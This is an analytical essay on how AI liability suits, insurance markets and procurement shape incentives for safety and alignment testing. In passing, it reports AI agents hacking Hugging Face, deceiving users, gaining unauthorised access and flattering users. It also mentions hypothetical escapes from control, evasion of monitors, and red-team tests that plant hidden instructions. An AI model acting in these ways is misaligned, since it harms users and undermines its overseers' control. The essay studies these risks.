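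Strict product liability applies only to products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. It made a similar argument when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes courts as divided on how to classify online platforms. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families would still have their negligence claims, and evidence of reasonable care would become more valuable to OpenAI.

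An earlier case went against the industry on this point. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) repeats a journalist's description of the ruling as AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". But Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no appeal court ruled on whether the app was a product.

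On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that range from encouraging suicide to bad tax advice. The states also object to sycophancy, the tendency of some models to flatter users and agree with them, which they treat as a way of making people dependent on the product. Alignment researchers study sycophancy too, so at least one alignment problem is already the subject of lawsuits.

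The state suits also cover AI agents that deceive people or commit computer crimes against their users' wishes. They cite OpenAI's own disclosures about the agent that hacked Hugging Face. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. A win for Iowa on that claim would give developers a financial reason to improve their tests for dangerous capabilities and alignment (levels 4 and 5).

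A company can respond to a suit over safety claims by getting better evidence or by making fewer claims, which is cheaper. The attorneys general also fault OpenAI for not fulfilling a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Other developers may conclude that publicly promising such research is risky, even if they intend to do it.

### What two companies changed

Character.AI changed its product repeatedly after Garcia sued. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced measures to keep minors out of sexual conversations on the day she filed. A year later, after several more suits, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November 2025. Fortune (2025) adds that it limited these users to two hours a day until then and launched a system for checking ages.

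Character.AI also promised to fund an independent non-profit called the AI Safety Lab. Futurism describes the lab's focus as alignment, while MLex (2025) describes it as safety in AI entertainment. The lab could produce research at level 6, but work on entertainment chatbots may have little to do with whether a more capable model has hidden goals.

The second case began in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. In October it announced that it had changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and that it would test whether future models encourage emotional reliance or mishandle mental-health emergencies. OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be more than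 a million people, enough for the company to measure whether its changes worked.

| Company | Change | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Age checks and limits on chat for minors | Product restrictions; testing them is level 3 |
| Character.AI | Funding for the AI Safety Lab | Possibly level 6 |
| OpenAI | Parental controls | A product feature; testing it is level 3 |
| OpenAI | Training the model to respond better to distress | Product improvement, with some overlap with level 6 |
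| OpenAI | New tests for emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies | Level 3 |

The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but they were not the only pressure. Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators, and both companies were getting a lot of bad publicity. The changes may not have solved the problem. Child-safety advocates praised Character.AI's age limit, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks and about wider harms. An age limit also does not help the adults in the coordinated cases.

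### Why a company might prefer not to know

In an American lawsuit, each side can use discovery to demand relevant documents from the other before trial. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) expects plaintiffs to seek developers' internal safety evaluations and red-teaming records. Cooley warns that the audit reports Illinois requires could also become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation.

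A test that finds nothing wrong helps a company defend itself in court, but one that finds a fault proves that the company knew about it. American juries can then award punitive damages, which punish the company for its behaviour, on top of compensation for the victim.

Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million in compensation for harm from an untested product. Testing it and fixing the worst faults would cost $2 million and halve the harm, reducing expected compensation to $20 million. But the test records would show that the developer knew about the remaining faults. If punitive damages tripled what it owed for those faults, it would pay $60 million in damages plus $2 million for testing, a total of $62 million. The developer would therefore save $22 million by not testing, even though testing would halve the harm.

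These numbers are invented. A company that avoids testing also takes risks. If its competitors test for a danger, its failure to do so is evidence of negligence. Employees may testify that they warned managers, and several whistleblowers have spoken out about OpenAI. In Europe, a developer with missing records could be unable to rebut a presumption that its product was defective. The largest developers also have less choice about testing, because the EU requires them to evaluate their models and Illinois will require yearly audits.

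Discovery therefore probably affects what companies write down more than whether they test at all. A developer might run a standard test but avoid an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. It might also limit how freely its engineers speculate in writing about strange results. Both habits would do more damage to alignment research than to routine product testing, because researchers who study deception are looking for problems they don't yet know how to fix.

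### Can lawyers keep the tests private?

One reply is that a company can put its lawyers in charge of sensitive tests. In the United States, legal privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule partly protects documents prepared for litigation. Cooley advises developers to review the role of privilege before their first audit.

This protection does not cover the underlying facts, so an engineer may still have to testify about what a model did. It also usually does not cover work that a company would have done anyway for business reasons. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The firm had worked under the direction of the bank's lawyers, but the court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report without a lawsuit. Developers that test every model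 before release could face the same argument. According to Reed Smith, communications with a company's in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU states.

Privilege also conflicts with the purpose of assurance. A company that shows a privileged report to a customer or an insurer may lose the protection, but if the report stays with its lawyers, outsiders have no evidence to rely on. Privilege may make a cautious company more willing to look for faults and fix them quietly, but it does little for other developers, who could have learned from a published result.

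American evidence law gives limited protection to companies that improve a product after an accident. Plaintiffs generally cannot use the improvement to prove that the company had been negligent. But California does not apply this rule to strict product liability, which is one of the main claims in the coordinated ChatGPT cases. The rule also does not cover tests that a company ran before the injury.

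### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets a stated condition, such as passing an audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) support a limited version that would protect people who research or audit AI safety in good faith, provided that auditors follow established best practices and that the protection leaves no "liability gap" for victims. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear being sued by a developer, while the developer would remain liable for any harm its model caused.

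As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given an AI developer a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage if a state-approved private body had certified its model. Legislators later dropped this defence, and under the final law an audit can serve only as relevant evidence.

Supporters of liability shields for certified companies argue that the shields give companies a strong reason to submit to outside checks, and that companies cannot plan if juries decide afterwards what counts as safe. A shield would increase demand for certificates, but it could reduce spending on safety. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million in damages, and research costing $30 million would halve that. Without a shield, the developer funds the research, because it cuts expected damages by $50 million. If a $5 million certificate removes all liability, the developer buys the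 certificate and drops the research. Its spending falls from $30 million to $5 million, the expected harm stays at $100 million, and victims bear the loss.

The result would be better if certifiers required the research, or if the liability shield expired when new evidence of danger appeared. But a certifier that developers choose and pay has a reason to ask for less. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A weaker benefit, such as letting developers use a good audit as evidence of care, gives them less reason to hire an auditor but leaves them a reason to keep reducing harm after they pass the audit.

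### Punitive damages for near misses

None of these replies deals with harms too large for a company to pay for. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes that courts charge developers for those risks in advance, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that are closely related to a possible catastrophe. His framework also includes strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

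The earlier example shows how this could work. The developer faces a 0.10% chance of causing a $1 trillion harm but can pay only $50 billion of it. It therefore ignores an expected harm of $950 million, which is 0.10% of the other $950 billion. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a near miss, in which an agent escapes human control and does damage that the developer can afford. If the developer expected a court to add $9.5 billion in punitive damages in such a case, its expected liability would rise by 10% of that sum, or $950 million, which equals the expected harm it would otherwise ignore.

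If the research halved both the chance of a near miss and the chance of a catastrophe, the developer would save $475 million in expected punitive damages, plus the $25 million that it already had reason to care about. The research would then be worth $500 million to the developer, the same as to society, so the developer would be willing to pay $100 million for it.

The proposal depends heavily on the link between near misses and catastrophes. A developer could also save $475 million by installing a monitor that stops small escapes but would fail against a more capable model with the same unintended goal. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might remove the warning signs without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would base damages on how much preventing a particular harm would also reduce the larger risk. That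 is the right principle, but judges and juries would have to settle a question on which alignment researchers disagree.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, an award of $9.5 billion would be 950 times the compensation. Courts would also have to punish a company for harm that might never happen, which would be a new use of punitive damages. A legislature could create a separate charge for catastrophic risk, but it would have the same difficulty estimating the probabilities.

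Weil also recognises cases his proposal would not cover. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, he says liability handles uninsurable risks poorly if they are unlikely to produce warning shots, because there would be no smaller harm to sue over first. An example would be a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist control. He also does not think courts could hold a leading developer responsible for prompting its competitors to hurry and take less care.

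Some plaintiffs are suing to prevent harm before it happens. On 12 November 2026 a coalition of online-safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A court order could restrain a company even if it had too little money to pay damages. If a judge allowed development to resume only after proof of safety, alignment evaluations would be worth almost as much to the companies as their future models. But courts are usually reluctant to act on an injury that is neither present nor imminent, and lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* in September were sceptical of such suits.

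## Do insurers require AI systems to be tested?

Most insurers do not require tests of their clients' AI systems. A few specialists do, and they mainly ask for product tests at level 3 of the scale. Other insurers either leave AI unmentioned in their policies or exclude it, and neither approach rewards a client for testing. Insurers are least willing to cover catastrophic risks, the ones that might lead them to ask for alignment evaluations.

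### How insurance could pay for testing

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how much a client will cost it in claims, then adding its expenses, a profit and a margin for uncertainty. If one vendor of AI hiring tools is likely to cause $50,000 of claims a year and another $200,000, an insurer that can't tell them apart will charge both about the same. The safer vendor can get a lower price only by showing that it is safer. It therefore has a reason to pay for tests, and the insurer has a reason to ask for them.

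Insurance can also create moral hazard, meaning that a company whose insurer pays for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the ways insurers counter this. They make clients bear part of each loss, set premiums individually, monitor clients, insist on safety standards and refuse to pay some claims. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard. Trout expects the best results for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a product's buyers, because market forces already discourage many ordinary faults.

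Insurers have sometimes paid for research too. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Allen (2026) points out that American car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute's crash tests have influenced car design for decades. They helped every car maker, much as a better test for deception would help every AI developer. But car insurers pay claims every day and can see which cars cause them, while AI insurers have very few claims to learn from.

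### From silence to exclusions

Until recently, most business insurance covered AI unintentionally, because policies didn't exclude it. If a company's AI system injured someone, its general liability insurer would usually pay. Insurers call this silent cover. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker quoted by Allen, concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks. If so, they can't offer companies a discount for reducing those risks.

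In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The table follows descriptions from Verisk, ISO's parent company, reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). The examples are illustrative.

| Form | What it removes from a general liability policy | Example of a claim |
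|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An advertisement written by AI defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work | A machine running faulty AI-written code injures its operator |

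The exclusions define generative AI broadly. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the definition in CG 40 47 includes any machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. But the supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with AI would lose little coverage, because discrimination claims come under a separate employment policy. Allen reports that such policies still cover claims over AI hiring tools.

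It is not yet clear how many insurers use the exclusions. Allen counts more than 60 insurers that have applied to state regulators to adopt AI exclusions, including Chubb and Travelers, and puts the approval rate above 80%. But approval doesn't oblige an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September study in which the research organisation RAND found that the largest group of insurers still neither covered nor excluded AI explicitly. RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO forms.

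Allen also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that seems to contradict RAND. It checks 14 AI risks against eight types of corporate policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of these are probably losses that such policies never covered, with or without AI. Patent infringement, for instance, normally needs specialist insurance. The table is therefore weak evidence that insurers have recently withdrawn cover for AI risks, and RAND's reading of insurers' filings is a better guide.

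Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W.R. Berkley filed an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant might lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentions AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Verisk confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

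An exclusion applies whether or not a company tests its AI, so it does not directly encourage testing. It could help indirectly, because a company that loses its cover must pay for its own mistakes and so has more reason to be careful. The company may also look for a specialist insurer that asks more demanding questions.

### What specialist insurers ask for

Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, is the policy most closely tied to testing. The insurer and the client agree on a performance level for a particular AI system, and the policy pays if the system falls below it. For example, if they agreed on 95% accuracy for a mortgage-screening tool and its accuracy later fell to 91%, the client could claim. Munich Re can't price such a policy without knowing how the system performs, and Allen reports that Munich Re itself evaluated one mortgage-screening tool before insuring it.

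Other specialists cover a wider range of losses. Armilla insures companies against underperformance, invented answers and breaches of regulation, with limits of up to $25 million per client. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, pays when someone sues a client over generative AI. Because it needs to predict lawsuits as well as errors, court records may be as useful to it as test results. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million in coverage and requires clients to pass its own certification.

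Larger insurers tend to ask for less technical evidence. Beazley's underwriters ask applicants about AI governance, which mostly produces level 1 documents. AXA XL added AI cover to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or run their own generative models, so a firm that only subscribes to ChatGPT can't buy it. This restriction makes sense for the insurer because a company that controls its model can show how it works, but it excludes most businesses that use AI.

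The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and found that underwriters collect little information about how their clients use AI. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, over 90% said they needed cover for AI threats, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Buyers may not follow through on what they say in a survey, but the answers suggest that the shortage of AI insurance is not mainly due to a lack of interested customers.

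### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC has the most detailed public testing requirements of any AI insurer. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched with $15 million in funding and a founding team that included a former Anthropic employee and the former chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents, such as a customer-service system that can look up an account and issue a refund. It covers a particular agent in use, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, which is used to certify a company's management procedures.

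It has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The table gives some examples.

| Control | What the company must do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability rules | Assign responsibility, approve uses and plan for failures | 1 and 2 |
| Invented answers (D002) | Have outside experts test for them at least every three months | 3 |
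| Harmful outputs (C009) | Have outsiders test for bias, dangerous advice and deception at least every three months | 3 |
| Use of tools (D004) | Have testers try to make the agent act without authority | 3, with some overlap with 5 |
| Catastrophic misuse | Implement or document safeguards | 1 if the company only documents them |

The wording in the second row comes from myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, the wording in the third from LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells AI testing, and the wording in the last from CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Because the last row uses the word "or", a vendor may be able to meet a control about catastrophe without running any test.

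Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the certification process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first compares the client's safeguards with the standard and helps the client fix any gaps. It then tests the agent with realistic attacks, including hiding instructions in material the agent reads and trying to extract private data. Finally, an accredited auditor, such as Schellman or BSI, examines the evidence and decides whether the client meets the standard. Sensiba, another auditor, says its staff must review production code, settings and logs, and that each agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts. The audit is yearly, with new technical tests every quarter.

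Quarterly tests are valuable because a developer can change the model behind an agent at any time. However, AIUC controls much of the process. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the auditors, and the client chooses both the auditor and which agent to submit. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if it certified a dangerous agent and then had to pay for the damage. That answer is weaker if other insurers carry most of the risk.

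The standard addresses alignment only indirectly. Suppose an agent tries to issue an unauthorised refund and a payment control blocks it. An insurer can count this as a success because there was no loss. An alignment researcher would want to know why the agent tried, and whether a more capable version would have found a way round the control. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, recommends recording what agents do instead of relying on the reasoning they display, which it argues may not match how they reached their decisions. Recording actions is sensible for settling claims, but it gives insurers no reason to pay for research into what the agent was trying to achieve.

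### How much testing a premium can pay for

In a hypothetical example, a company pays $500,000 a year for insurance with a $25 million limit (a premium of 2% of the limit). Its insurer offers a 20% discount if an outside firm tests the AI system. This would save the company $100,000 a year, so the discount alone would justify spending at most that much on testing. Quarterly tests at $30,000 each would cost $120,000 a year, so the company would need another reason to run them.

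The insurer has to make the discount pay as well. If $300,000 of the premium covers expected claims, a $100,000 discount is worthwhile only if testing reduces those claims by a third. (It might also be worthwhile if the offer attracted safer clients, whose claims would have been lower anyway.)

A company could spend considerably more on testing if its insurer made tests a condition of cover, because it would then compare the price of testing with the value of being insured at all. If a bank would sign a $2 million contract only with an insured supplier, $120,000 of testing could easily be worth it. This is one reason to expect AIUC's approach to produce more testing than a discount would, although an insurer with strict conditions may lose clients to one without them.

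Even discounts on the largest policies would not fund a research programme. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. At the same hypothetical rates, its premium would be $6 million and its discount $1.2 million. That discount might pay for several good evaluations.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance. Insurers first sold small specialist policies in the late 1990s, then gradually removed cyber risks from ordinary policies as a separate market grew. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, value the US cyber insurance market at $16.6 billion and expect AI insurance to develop similarly. They consider fears that AI is uninsurable exaggerated or unwarranted. They may well be right that AI insurance will sell, but the size of the cyber market does not show whether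 insurance made anyone more secure.

The optimistic view is that cyber insurers' requirements have improved security across the industry. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, takes this view. It describes how applicants for cyber insurance must answer a long questionnaire about their safeguards, and how those with better safeguards pay less.

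Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, academics who studied the record in 2025, reached a much less favourable conclusion. According to Allen's summary of their work, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, kept their security requirements shallow and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also regularly reimbursed clients for ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks. Both accounts agree that insurers used questionnaires, but they disagree about whether the answers were accurate and led to fewer losses. On that question, a study of the market is stronger evidence than a description of the forms.

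Competition explains much of the failure. If one insurer demands an expensive test and another asks ten easy questions for the same premium, most clients will choose the second. The first insurer may also see no benefit for years, because serious attacks are irregular. Trout also notes the criticism that some insurers have encouraged clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

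Allen seems to hold both views of cyber insurance. He first writes that underwriters' requirements determined what corporate cyber security looked like in practice, then accepts much of the sceptics' case and calls the market a cautionary tale. His explanation is that cyber insurers had no tools to see inside their clients' systems, did not pool data on incidents and never agreed on standards that auditors could check. AIUC-1 is meant to address the lack of tools and standards, but it does not remove the temptation for insurers to undercut a stricter competitor.

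### Why the largest losses are hard to insure

Insurance works best when losses are independent. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of making a $10 million claim in a given year, it should expect ten claims a year, costing $100 million in total. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is less than 1 in 500, so $200 million will cover almost any year.

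Now suppose all 1,000 companies rent the same model, and a single fault in it would affect them all. In 99 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in the remaining year there are 1,000, costing $10 billion in total. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs to hold fifty times as much money to survive the bad year. Selling more policies to users of the same model makes the problem worse.

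Besides a shared model, RAND's list of things that could cause many losses at once includes an attack that works on many AI systems and a legal shock, in which a court ruling suddenly makes a common practice unlawful. Testing can reduce the risk from such attacks but does little about legal shocks, since a system can work exactly as its developer intended and still break a newly interpreted law.

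AI also does badly on other standard tests of insurability. Allen cites a Geneva Association assessment that found it fails three of nine criteria outright. The largest possible loss is too big, there is no stable average loss to base a premium on, and clients know much more about their systems than insurers do. Past losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover.

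Better evaluations would help with the last of these problems. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re, another reinsurance broker, argues that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced". Gallagher Re's main example was Mythos, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Pocock accepts that insurers can still price a closed model, but they will add a large allowance for what they don't know. They may also treat a developer's size and reputation as signs of safety, which would push more clients towards the same few models.

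Gallagher Re does not think existing benchmarks are good enough for insurers either. Benchmarks measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, but insurers need to know how often it fails, how badly, and whether it will fail for many clients at once. Developers also train models in ways that raise their scores on well-known tests. Gallagher Re therefore wants tests with realistic inputs and deliberate attacks, repeated as the model changes. If insurers paid for such tests of the underlying models, the money could reach levels 4 and 5.

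For now, insurers are waiting for reliable tests before they offer more cover, while testing firms are waiting for insurers to require their work, which would make it easier for them to invest. Partnership on AI therefore describes insurance as "not a ready-made lever" for increasing the use of assurance. It adds that insurance mainly deals with legal liability and does not suit every kind of AI risk. A liability insurer has no risk to price if no court would hold the developer responsible for the harm.

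### Compulsory cover and shared pools

Governments could require developers to insure against catastrophes. Insurers would then have a reason to worry about damage that a developer could never pay for, at least up to the policy's limit. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped write the EU's code of practice, has called for compulsory liability insurance modelled on the rules for nuclear power.

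Trout argues for a narrow insurance requirement that would apply only to a few leading developers and only to catastrophic risks. It would encourage these developers to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its clients. They could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a wholly owned subsidiary. Trout thinks a broad requirement for ordinary risks would do less good. He now works for AIUC, which might benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though other organisations funded the research.

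A mutual insurer could fund alignment research that would benefit many developers but that none would pay for alone. If a $60 million project would reduce expected losses by $20 million at each of five developers, a mutual that insured all five would save $100 million in expected claims, so it would gain by funding the research and sharing the results. Its members would also have a financial reason to object if one of them took reckless risks. Of the insurance arrangements discussed here, a mutual creates the most direct commercial reason to spend at level 6.

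*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report by AIUC with co-authors from insurers, Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, also discusses a mutual for developers. It covers two other ideas: catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, and government support for extreme losses, including loss of control. As Allen describes the scheme, private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million of a loss, and an industry fund would cover the next layer, up to the low tens of billions of dollars. With a $20 billion fund, the two layers would pay about 2% of a $1 trillion loss, so taxpayers and victims would bear nearly all of it.

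Compulsory insurance has serious problems, however. An insurer would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and a bad estimate could make a reckless developer look safe. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has also warned that premiums stop reflecting risk if courts do not hold companies liable. A law that required insurance but shielded developers from lawsuits would therefore give insurers little reason to demand tests. Trout, writing for LawAI, agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that a lot would have to go right before insurers made AI much safer.

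Allen objects to copying the nuclear scheme because America has only about a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, while companies use AI models in millions of places. This is a strong objection to a single scheme for everyone who uses AI, but it is less of a problem for Trout's proposal because there are only a handful of leading developers to insure.

### The CSIS proposals

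Allen makes four proposals for how the US government could make AI easier to insure. The first is a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report minor incidents anonymously and with some legal protection, as American pilots do with near misses, while a new law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. The database would help insurers work out which tests predict losses, though it would not directly require anyone to buy a test. Even Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI well, want regulators to require this kind of data.

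His second proposal is for state and federal officials to review the new exclusions together and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London required its insurers to make similar declarations about cyber risks from 2020. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, but their clients would at least know that they needed other cover. His third proposal is a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, which would pay only after private insurers and the industry had paid their share. If the government charged too little for it, the backstop would itself create moral hazard.

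The fourth proposal would do most for assurance. Allen wants governments to license independent verification organisations and speed up the development of the standards they use, so that insurers can rely on these organisations' examinations of clients. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows up to five such bodies in a pilot from July 2027. Taking part is voluntary, but a company that passes can use the result as evidence in court. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this model, also paid for Allen's paper.

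Law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could similarly look for a credit rating agency that would rate their products highly. Allen replies that verifiers would need a public licence and could not own shares in their clients, and that insurers would still have their own money at stake. The point about insurers' money is the most persuasive, but it applies only to losses they have agreed to cover. A licence sets a minimum standard, but licensed verifiers could still compete for clients by being less demanding than their rivals.

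Allen suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner could, without a new law, encourage insurers to charge less for AI systems that pass a recognised test, or to restore cover they had excluded. A discount would probably pay for modest product tests, as in the earlier example. Restored cover could be worth much more to a company whose customers insist on insurance, and would give it a stronger reason to pay for a demanding test.

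## What proof do government and corporate buyers ask for?

Most buyers ask for documents and process certificates (levels 1 and 2 of the scale). Some also ask for product tests (level 3), usually of security or bias. Hardly any ask for evidence about a model's goals. Even the US federal government has used its contracts mainly to protect its data and avoid politically biased answers. A buyer of that size could probably make frontier developers accept independent audits if it gave them enough notice.

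### One purchase, from questionnaire to contract

Suppose the supermarket chain is ready to license the software that ranks job applicants. Its purchasing department would probably start with a security questionnaire, because the vendor will hold applicants' personal data. The Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire, a common one for cloud services, has 261 questions. The chain might add its own questions about AI, such as which company's language model the product uses and whether that company may train on applicants' CVs.

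The table shows a typical sequence, though every buyer has its own list.

| Stage | What the chain asks for | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | Answers to a questionnaire on security and AI | Documents |
| Security review | A SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate | Process certificates |
| Security review | Results of a paid attack on the product, including hidden instructions in CVs | Measured behaviour |
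| Legal review | Instructions, a description of the training data and bias statistics | Documents and measured behaviour |
| Trial | The software's rankings of past applicants | Measured behaviour |
| Contract | Warranties, notice of incidents and model changes, and a right to audit | Promises |
| Renewal | An up-to-date report or certificate | Process certificates |

The questionnaire costs the buyer least, but it is the weakest evidence because the vendor is describing itself. Vendors can also automate their answers. On AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, the start-up Delve advertises AI agents that help fill out security questionnaires.

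A trial lets the chain see the product at work, but it may be too small to reveal bias. If the software shortlisted 50 of 250 men and 40 of 250 women, the difference might be due to chance. Software that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The chain therefore needs results from larger tests, run by the vendor or an outsider.

The contract alone can't fix this later. A right to audit does little if the chain never uses it, and the vendor can't grant a right to inspect the developer it rents the language model from. A duty to notify the chain of model changes is more useful, because a bias test of the old model may be weak evidence about the new one.

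It is uncertain how often AI buyers insist on outside proof, but the practice is much better established in security. deepdelver (2026), an anonymous customer of Delve, writes in *Delve* that large businesses expect practically every technology supplier to have had a SOC 2 audit within the past year. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, meeting such standards can decide whether a company wins a bid.

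### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation decides which activities the system covers, adopts an AI policy and gives named people responsibility for it. It must assess its risks, decide what to do about them and consider how its AI could affect individuals and society. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct any faults.

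An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, testing and suppliers. An organisation can leave out a control if it explains why.

The certifier usually reads the documents first, then interviews staff and samples records. At the hiring vendor, an auditor might pick one software release and check that engineers planned a bias test, recorded the result and obtained the approval the vendor's procedures require. If the vendor allows women's average scores to be up to 10% lower than men's, and the test showed a gap of 8%, the auditor would probably have no objection. The auditor would not normally rerun the test or decide whether 10% was fair. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

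In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained a management certificate from Schellman, one of the firms that also audit against AIUC-1. One of Anthropic's models later gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Management certificates are not meant to rule out such incidents.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for particular services, so a buyer has to check that a certificate covers the product it wants. The total number of certified organisations is uncertain because many bodies issue certificates and no complete public list exists.

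Certifiers charge mainly by the day, and larger organisations need more audit days. If the hiring vendor needed eight days at $2,000 each (both illustrative figures), its first audit would cost $16,000. Staff time for writing procedures and collecting records could easily cost more.

Certifying a product can be much slower. According to a 2021 survey cited by DSIT, approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for cyber-security certification, took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. A buyer that asked every AI vendor for something similar might have few vendors to choose from. This is one reason management certificates are popular with purchasing departments, even though they reveal less about the product.

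### How SOC 2 reports differ

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on how a company protects its systems and its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the company's security controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

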